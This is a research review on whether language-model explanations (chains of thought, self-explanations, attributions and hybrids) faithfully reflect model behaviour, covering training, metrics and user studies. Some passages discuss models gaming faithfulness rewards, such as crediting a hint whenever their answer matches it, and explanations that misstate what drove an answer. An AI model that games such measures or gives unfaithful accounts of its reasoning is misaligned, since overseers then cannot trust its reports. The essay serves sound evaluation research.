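Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection most directly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three models on one faithfulness measure at a time, using pairs of best and worst chains of thought, and then scored them on the other measures. Four of the measures edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. If the model relies on the chain, every edit except the paraphrase should change its answer. Another measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain and checks whether its answer changes.

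Training on one of the four editing measures raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected if the measures were unrelated. Training on the unlearning measure was more reliable, raising scores on the four editing measures and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases. CC-SHAP, which Sun and colleagues used only for testing, also generally improved after training on the editing measures. Because the measures work in very different ways, these results suggest that training teaches more than how to score well on the measure used. However, DPO raised scores by only 0.02 on average, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy rose in every run on one dataset and barely changed on average on the other.

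Training a model to do better on one measure can also lower its score on another. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react to inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model that learns to change its answer when its reasoning changes may also change it when only the wording is different.

Rewarding a model for mentioning an influence may teach it only a shortcut. In the experiment with opinions, the suggested answer was always wrong, so a model could earn most of the reward by crediting the opinion whenever its own answer matched the suggestion. It could do this without knowing what it would have answered otherwise. Random words offer no such clue, which may be why training on them transferred so poorly to other datasets.

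Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters, rewarding a chain of thought if another model could use it to predict the trained model's answer to a changed question, such as the same question without a hint. If no chain passed this test, the trained model rewrote its own until one did. Training made chains that passed more likely and chains that failed less likely. A monitor's score for detecting the influence of hints, which reflects both influences caught and false alarms avoided, rose by 35 points. When the questions were changed in more varied ways, predictions improved by only 2 points.

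The improvement also failed to extend to hints *against* an answer, such as a professor who doubts that it is B. A model that had learned to credit a hint whenever its answer agreed with it would fail in this way, but Hase and Potts had not trained on such hints, which could also explain the failure. A better test would use cases in which the model would have given the suggested answer without the hint, because a model following this rule would wrongly credit the hint. The data from Cheah and colleagues should contain some of these cases, since a model sometimes makes the suggested mistake without the hint.

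## How far can the faithfulness scores behind these results be trusted?

Training a model on a faithfulness measure can raise its score without improving its explanations. A hybrid method can have a similar advantage without training. If its post-hoc half finds important words by deleting them, it will tend to do well on a measure that also deletes words.

### Methods that resemble their tests

A hypothetical classifier starts each review with a 0.20 probability of a positive label. It adds 0.65 if the review contains "great" or "superb", with nothing extra for both, and 0.05 if the review contains "finale". The review "Great, superb finale" therefore gets 0.90.

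Deleting either "great" or "superb" doesn't change the model's output because the other word is still there. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of 0, and "finale" 0.05. Suppose the model's self-explanation instead gives "great" and "superb" 0.5 each and "finale" 0, which is close to the truth.

| Test | Occlusion | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the effects of single deletions (higher is better) | 1 | −1 |
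| Drop after deleting the top word (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drop after deleting the top two words (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Loss when only the top word remains (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Occlusion scores best on the two tests that delete one word at a time, which is also how occlusion works, and falls far short of the best score on the other two. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that no explanation can beat occlusion on two published measures: the rank correlation in the first row, and how often deleting the top-ranked word flips the label.

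They also point out that researchers could search directly for the explanation with the best score. Their algorithm ranks the words from the top down, trying each remaining word in the next place and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film reviews, it reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for LIME, 0.51 for occlusion and 0.22 for random scores. Conversely, one can define a measure on which any given explanation method comes first, such as closeness to that method's own output.

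A faithfulness score can still be informative when the explanations were chosen to do well on it. Zhou and Shah found that explanations produced by such a search also did well on average on other deletion measures and were competitive in tests where the right answer was known, although they had expected that the explanations might exploit the original measure and fail elsewhere. The study covered one small sentiment classifier and no self-explanations, so it doesn't show that the same holds for hybrids. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* acknowledges the circularity by calling its training targets "pseudo-faithful". The targets were chosen because they were "more likely to be judged as faithful".

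### Opposite verdicts on the same explanations

Even without circularity, two reasonable criteria can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each on or off, whose score is 20 when all four are on. An explanation selects a pair of features. Sufficiency is again the drop in score when only that pair is on, and comprehensiveness the drop when only that pair is off:

| Selected features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
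|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

Features 2 and 3 are the best explanation by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are the best by comprehensiveness. Occlusion would select the pair in the last row, because deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Occlusion's scores have a perfect infidelity of 0 when the perturbations are single deletions, but its top pair is the worst of the three by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

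Shanklin and colleagues argue that this disagreement arises because the criteria test different claims, not because of measurement error. One tests whether the answer depended on the listed features, and the other tests whether those features would have been enough to produce it. The right criterion therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

Their example is a loan rejection. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values, which split the joint effect evenly, giving each factor 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list the missed payments and the inquiries. But if the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it would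 lower the log-odds by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough for the penalty, as with "great" and "superb".

The four-feature model proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show how common they are. The analysis also covers only attribution scores and selected features, so its results don't directly apply to written rationales or counterfactuals.

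### Four objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, without experiments of their own, that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Four of their objections apply to almost any method that changes an input and queries the model again, so they can affect both the perturbation part of a hybrid method and the measure that scores it.

| Objection | Effect on the measure | Effect on the perturbation half |
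|---|---|---|
| Outputs vary between runs | An edit that did nothing can appear to matter | Chance flips enter the scores or pass as counterfactuals |
| Small changes in wording matter | Deleting a comma can count as removing evidence | The method may name the comma as a reason |
| Deletions produce unnatural text | The model may be reacting to broken text, even by refusing to answer | The same, except in methods that leave the text intact or rewrite it fluently |
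| The model may answer from stored knowledge | A correct explanation can fail because the answer stays the same | Evidence that the model used gets little or no credit |

Circularity and disagreement between criteria affect only the score, not whether the flips that Ellmer observes are real.

Occlusion and deletion measures both test importance by deleting parts of the input, so they can share the same errors. If deleting a comma flips a label, occlusion ranks the comma first, and a deletion measure then gives that ranking a high score. A self-explanation that names "superb" scores lower. In this way, a hybrid could outscore a self-explanation on the published measures while giving readers a worse account of the answer.

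Stored knowledge is the hardest of the four problems. Suppose an explanation cites a passage's statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the model still answers "Canberra" after someone deletes that sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model didn't need the sentence. But the model may have used the sentence originally and relied on memory only after the deletion. The rule with "great" and "superb" raises the same problem, but here editing the passage cannot remove the model's memory. Questions about invented things avoid this problem, and the Ellmer team's datasets of fictional books and car parts come close to that.

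### How much the choice of test matters

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured some of these effects. They tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then calculated how much of the model's original signal survived:

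$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Here $f(r)$ is the model's output after the change and $f(\varnothing)$ is its output on an empty text. An explanation's *win rate* is the share of 50 random selections of the same size that it beats on this test.

In one illustration, the model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the review's probability to 0.72, with a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them lowers it to 0.61, with a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

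The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate of attention fell 44 points, from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. This is an outlier, since the median difference on short texts was 1.7 points. For Qwen on the same task, the win rate was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, five had win rates with deletion and replacement that fell on different sides of the 55% threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

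They also report that with deletion, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 set-ups, and call these explanations "anti-faithful". Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, so "no better than random" would describe them more accurately. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient explanations, which often gave the highest rank to function words at the start of a sentence.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across five versions of the same instruction to GPT-2, attention's win rate on film reviews ranged from 43% to 73%. GPT-2 labelled only 52% to 74% of these reviews correctly, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

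A further experiment shows why a random baseline is necessary. Basu and Chakraborty scored steps in the chains of thought of ten newer models, once with raw removal scores and once against random selections. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost any steps damaged the answer, but the selected steps beat only 19% of random selections.

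### Fluent replacements

One reply to the objection about unnatural text is to write better perturbations. Researchers call texts unlike those a model learned from *out-of-distribution*, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is an earlier treatment of the problem. Mihaila, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's surrogate but have a language model fill the gaps:

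1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one new text for each choice, leaving the kept words exactly as they were. In half of the 20 texts the replacements should preserve the label, and in the other half they should change it.
3. Query the classifier on each text.
4. Fit a linear surrogate, giving more weight to texts that are similar to the original in wording and meaning.

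Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. They compared each method's scores with the words that human annotators had marked. The measure is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.50:

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
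| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three tasks. Mihaila and colleagues emphasise that it improved on LIME by up to 135%, but on the task with the 135% gain, LIME was far worse than random and LIME-LLM was only about 0.10 better than random.

A more basic limitation is that agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe the result as better fidelity. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between such agreement and their win rates for three models on e-SNLI. Claude can also predict which words people consider important, which could influence its replacements and therefore the scores.

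Even when the altered text is fluent, a word's score still depends partly on the mix of replacements the researcher uses. In "Slow but superb", replacing "superb" with "wonderful" would leave the label positive and make "superb" look unimportant, while replacing it with "mediocre" would make it look decisive. LIME-LLM shows that perturbations can be fluent with only 20 samples, but its experiments don't show that the resulting explanations are more faithful.

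### Equal amounts of text

To avoid all-or-nothing deletion, some newer measures keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures reward methods for giving high scores overall, which keeps more words. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on the sufficiency measure, with 0.132 compared to 0.089 for integrated gradients.

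Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. After the correction, the two methods get the same result for every $\pi$.

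With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models tested, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. The perturbation also remains unnatural, because it blanks out the internal representations of words. Equal size is still a sensible requirement for any comparison, including one between a short self-explanation and a long hybrid one. Fayyaz and colleagues met this requirement by masking the same number of words for every method.

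### Repeated runs and planted causes

Repeated runs help distinguish the effect of an edit from random variation in the model's outputs. If a model labels a text positive 80% of the time, two runs on the identical text disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), so with a single run per version, an edit that has no effect could appear to change the label. With 50 answers to each of two versions and probabilities near one half, the difference between them has a standard error of 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect in one question but not a small one.

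Repetition doesn't help with the other objections, since a model can give the same wrong reason every time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a study of medical decision support, warns against treating consistency as a sign of faithfulness, and against relying on accuracy or agreement between models.<br>

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same kind of inserted-word test as Wang and Atanasova. If inserting a word changes the model's answer, that word is a known cause of the change, and the model's explanation should mention it. The researchers draw no conclusion when the answer stays the same, so a model that mentioned every inserted word would get a perfect score.

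The reward that Cheah and colleagues used in training closes this loophole, but it can penalise a correct explanation. For example, inserting "superb" into a review that already contains "great" may leave the label unchanged, even though either word alone would have been enough to produce it.

Deletion methods also find planted causes easily, because deleting the inserted text restores the original text and with it the model's original answer.

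### A standard for claims about hybrids

No single measure avoids all these problems, but a claim that a hybrid is more faithful than its components should meet four requirements:

1. It uses at least one measure of faithfulness on which neither component was built.
2. It compares the hybrid with each component alone, and with random choices of the same size, using the same number of queries where cost matters.
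3. It changes the text in at least two ways and repeats the queries if the answers vary.
4. It includes factors that had no effect, so that an explanation cannot succeed by mentioning everything.

The prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used might meet the first requirement, since it needs no deletions or attribution scores. It should include explanations from other models as a control, because these gave most of the same benefit as the model's own explanations.

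The extra measure has to test faithfulness. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, with an average rating of 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. This shows that training did little harm to readability, but it isn't evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

| Method | Measure on which neither component was built | Most important missing control |
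|---|---|---|
| Ellmer | None | A random shortlist |
| LAMP | None for faithfulness | The same weights with a different text |
| Faithfulness Serum | Planted hints | Shuffled scores, and hints that had no effect |
| Revision with important words | Inserted words | Randomly chosen words |
| Removal wrapper | Prediction of the model's answers | A filter that ignores the explanation |
| Training on attribution pairs | Agreement under a different attribution method | Explanations trained on shuffled scores |

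Faithfulness Serum and the revision method of Wang and Atanasova have the best evidence, because both reduced omissions on a measure not based on their attribution scores. The removal wrapper and the training on attribution pairs were also tested on a separate measure, but removal alone gave little or no gain and the training gave none. Chen and colleagues explicitly avoid judging faithfulness, so LAMP's low scores matter only for the stronger claims they make elsewhere.

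Ellmer's claim is mainly about cost. One way to support a claim about faithfulness would be to give Ellmer's explanations to a second model, have it predict the first model's decision on another real pair of records, and repeat the test with explanations built from random shortlists.

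## Do combined explanations help people understand or correct a model?

A combined explanation can score well on a faithfulness measure and still be useless to readers who want to predict what the model will do in other cases, notice wrong answers, or fix what caused them. Most of the evidence on these uses comes from testing self-explanations and attributions separately, and much of it measures what people liked rather than whether they did better at these tasks.

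### Predicting the next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put both kinds of explanation through the same prediction test. They used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The test has four steps:

1. Take two questions about the same passage.
2. Have a target model answer the first question, and obtain an explanation of that answer.
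3. Ask a judge, GPT-5-mini, to predict the target model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare both predictions with the target model's actual answer.

They ran this on 1,204 pairs of questions with three target models. The attributions came from MExGen, the method that scores sentences first and then looks inside the best one. A fixed template turned them into text, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected sentence and word as one fluent sentence. The self-explanations were a rationale written after the answer and a chain of thought. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

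| Explanation given to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 21.5 |

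Hong and Roth's "hybrid" version, in the second row, combines two attributions, a sentence and a word. They had the material to give the judge both a chain of thought and the top sentence but didn't, so the study doesn't test whether self-explanations and attributions work better together.

Fluent rewriting removed most of the value of the attributions. In one published example, the top sentence describes a method that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented in 1804 and an engine that he patented in 1805. GPT-4o-mini's rewrite mentioned only the patent, so a judge asked about the invention would not have had the relevant fact. The rewritten explanations were almost as long as the originals, at about 31 words compared with 36, but they used some of those words for phrases such as "the model appears to rely on".

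### What the judge learned

Hong and Roth's published judge prompts contain the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. The judge therefore had to guess how the target model would answer from a text the judge couldn't see. An attributed sentence supplies part of that text, so it could help the judge even if the target model never relied on it.

A control with random sentences partly addresses this. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. But the top sentence usually contains the answer to the first question. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to resemble answerable ones, so the second question may concern the same fact. A stricter control would use the sentence whose wording is closest to the first question, which ordinary software could find without querying the target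 model.

A chain of thought can also reveal the answer to the second question. In the published example of a success, that question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge first guessed 1890, then correctly switched to "not answerable" after reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine. The judge had learned a fact about the passage that any competent reader of it could have supplied.

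To find out how much of the gain was specific to the model, Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers:

| Model whose answers the judge predicted | Llama's chain of thought | Mistral's | Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

The judge predicted each model best when given that model's own chain of thought, but chains of thought from other models provided 91% of the gain on average, similar to what Mayne and colleagues found. On a second measure, which gives credit for partly correct predictions, Mistral's chain of thought was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen. Most of what the judge gained was therefore information about the task rather than about the model it was predicting.

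The value of an attribution also depended on which model judged it. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge for Llama, the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from the chain of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Adding the top word to the top sentence made no difference with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, but it cut the gain with GPT-5-mini by about half.

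Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each target model, with or without explanations in the training data. During testing, the small model was given the passage but no explanation. Adding the top sentence to the training data changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Adding chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral.

All these readers were language models. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the models' predictions resemble those of people, and people may find a long chain of thought harder to use than GPT-5-mini did.

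### Attributions that guide the writing

Two methods in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, combine a model's own explanations with post-hoc analysis. In both, the model that gives the answer also writes the explanation, guided by highlights taken from that model.

The method in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this through training. The researchers trained a model to label texts, extracted the words or phrases that mattered most to its labels, and encoded them as a graph. They then added a layer that reads the graph and retrained the model to produce both a label and an explanation, with human-written explanations as the target. Its explanations were more faithful on the inserted-word test than those from the same kind of model trained without the graph, and people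 rated them slightly higher. However, the extracted words and phrases are those that mattered to the model before retraining, while the explanation accompanies the retrained model's answer.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, guide the model without retraining it. Their method, CLUE, explains why a model is more or less sure of a fact-check. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the three probabilities:

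$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\ln P(y \mid X)$$

Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.64, and three equal probabilities give the maximum of 1.10. CLUE then proceeds as follows:

1. Use attention weights from the model's final layer to find pairs of phrases, each from a different text, that the model links strongly.
2. Have GPT-4o label each pair as agreement, disagreement or unrelated.
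3. Give the three highest-scoring pairs to the model, and ask for a verdict and an explanation of how they affect its certainty.

A second version also changes the model's attention as it writes, reducing the weight on everything outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth of its usual value in 100 parts of the network.

Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness by inserting random words and correlating the change in the model's uncertainty with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. With plain prompting, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03 across three models and two datasets, so the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. CLUE reversed this and consistently improved the correlation, but the highest value was only 0.10, so its explanations were still only weakly related to what changed the model's uncertainty.

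The model also used only some of the guidance. Even in the best case, its explanations covered 44% of the phrase pairs it had received, and 20% of the pairs they discussed were not among those supplied. An explanation can therefore leave out attributions that are sound.

People who compared the explanations found CLUE's more helpful, more informative and less repetitive than those from plain prompting. The thesis reports that the version of CLUE with adjusted attention was more faithful, but people rated the other version as more helpful.

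### What readers did with them

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether CLUE's explanations improve people's decisions. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims, each with a model's verdict and the model's certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open the two evidence documents behind the verdict. One group saw explanations made with CLUE, another saw ordinary rationales for the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

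| | CLUE explanation | Ordinary rationale | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Right decisions overall | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The third row averages the acceptance of correct verdicts and the rejection of wrong ones. Explanations did not significantly change which verdicts people accepted, although people rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The last row may show a real benefit, since people with explanations read less of the evidence and decided about as well as people without them.

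Access to the evidence documents probably explains much of this result. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and since it was one click away, it could make up for a poor explanation. Some of CLUE's explanations were also hard to follow. In one, the model connected "expended to" with "invested in building", and a participant described some explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

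Warren and colleagues edited the explanations before the study. They evened out the lengths and added missing information where an explanation did not discuss the phrases supplied for it. They also made every ordinary rationale begin by naming the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. These rationales came from prompting alone, so no procedure had measured that impact. Readers rated them at least as highly as CLUE's explanations, so they apparently could not tell from the wording which claims about influence were based on measurements.

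The study has no group that saw the highlighted phrases without the model's text. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested all four conditions, though with chest X-rays instead of text. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each judged 80 images with AI suggestions that were correct 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone, with a saliency map (a heat map of the regions that influenced the classification), with a written explanation from the same system, or with both. The map and the text appeared side by side, and neither influenced the other.

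Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. The map therefore offset the over-reliance that the text caused. Adding text to a map raised accuracy by only about one point in these cases.

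The combination did best when a correct suggestion came with a medically accurate explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy with both text and map was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. In the opposite cases, accuracy with both fell by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. Doctors can't use the combination only in the favourable cases, because they would need to know already whether the suggestion is right. The average over all cases, which showed no benefit, is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

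Participants preferred the version that led people to accept the most wrong suggestions. They ranked text alone highest, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, followed by text and map together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the map alone (3.11). They also believed that the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

Smaller pieces of evidence come from other tasks:

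- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and people recruited online AI suggestions with highlighting, written reasoning, both or neither. Whether people saw written reasoning made a significant difference to how they handled wrong suggestions, and whether they saw highlighting did not.
- In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people decided whether a machine translation was good enough to share, then reconsidered after receiving feedback on its quality. Over-reliance was 13.3% with written explanations and 10.0% with highlighted errors, while under-reliance was 18.1% and 25.6%. Both rates were lower still with a table of questions and answers that let people check the translation themselves (7.8% and 15.3%). No group saw text and highlights together.
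- *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) interviewed people who saw which words a classifier associated with fake reviews. With the words alone, they guessed at the reasons. When a language model added descriptions of possible patterns behind the words, they relied on the classifier more selectively. The language model was interpreting another system, so its text was not a self-explanation.

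Physicians' agreement with LAMP's coefficients is more like a rating than a test of performance, and there is little evidence on performance. None of these studies compares decisions made with a true hybrid to those made with each of its components alone, and the two that come closest found no overall improvement.

### Putting technical results into plain words

Herrewijnen and colleagues see a reason to combine the components anyway, observing that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use. An accurate table of attribution scores may still leave a loan officer with no idea what to do. A language model can put the scores into sentences, using vocabulary suited to the reader, and state how certain the result is. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat the self-explanation here as a way to present the results of a faithful method, not as evidence in its own right.

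Their condition that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, and their objections to perturbation cast doubt on many of the scores a self-explanation would convey. They mention studying a network's internal mechanisms as another approach, but add that only specialists can use it.

The condition is also stricter for some actions than for others. A doctor checking a system's diagnosis of pneumonia can benefit from an accurate remark about a shadow on the X-ray even if the system never used that shadow, because the doctor can look at the image. Someone repairing the system, or telling a rejected applicant what to change, needs to know what the decision depended on.

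The wording of an explanation can distort even faithful scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may leave out a factor, read too much into a score or invent a cause. They also warn that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation. The omissions in CLUE's explanations and the losses from rewriting in Hong and Roth's experiment show that such distortion happens in practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest restrictive prompts, a fixed output format and a step that checks the text against the original results as safeguards. They propose experiments on whether such explanations improve people's decisions, but have not run any.

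### A wrongly matched customer

An invented case shows what each component could contribute. A company uses a language model to find duplicate customer records, and it has merged two people:

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez |
| Date of birth | 12 March 1984 | 3 September 1991 |
| Address | 14 Mill Lane | 9 Station Road |
| Phone number | ends in 0182 | ends in 0182 |
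| Email | m.lopez84 | marialopez |

When asked for its reasons, the model replies that the names are identical, the email addresses are similar, and the difference in dates of birth is probably a typing error.

A data analyst who has only this reply can correct the individual case by separating the records, because a typing error is unlikely when the day, month and year all differ. Preventing the next mistake is harder, because the reply might lead the analyst to tell the model to ignore similar email addresses.

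With only a post-hoc analysis, the analyst changes one value in the second record at a time and queries the model again:

| Change to the second record | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Different phone number | 0.35 |
| Different name | 0.42 |
| Different email | 0.85 |
| No address | 0.89 |
| No date of birth | 0.90 |

The phone number mattered most, though the model never mentioned it, and the email hardly mattered. An instruction about emails would therefore have had almost no effect. But the table also makes the date of birth look irrelevant, and doesn't show why a model would disregard such an obvious conflict.

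The two together suggest another test. The remark about a typing error implies that the model noticed the conflict and explained it away, perhaps because something else had already made a match seem likely. The phone number is the obvious candidate, so the analyst changes the phone number and removes the date of birth in the same query:

| | Conflicting dates of birth | Second date removed |
|---|---|---|
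| Same phone number | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Different phone numbers | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The conflict between the dates lowers the probability by 0.27 when the phone numbers differ but by only 0.02 when they are the same, so a shared phone number removes most of this effect.

The analyst can now search for other merged records with the same phone number and different dates of birth, and have a person review them. The analyst can also add an instruction to the prompt that a shared number does not outweigh a conflicting date. Before using the new prompt, the analyst should test it on pairs whose correct answers are known. These should include real duplicates with a mistyped date, because the new instruction could wrongly separate them.

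The model's remark did not need to be complete to be useful here, because the analyst used it only to choose a test. The analyst could have found the same interaction without it by testing all ten pairs of the five attributes, which would have taken a few more queries. With 30 attributes there are 435 pairs, so a good hint would save many more queries.

If the analyst then asks the model to write up the findings for customer service, the analyst needs to check the text against the two tables. The results support the statement that the shared phone number made the model much more likely to report a match. They don't support a broader claim such as "The system merged the records because the customers live in the same household", which would sound reasonable even though no test examined households and the addresses are different.
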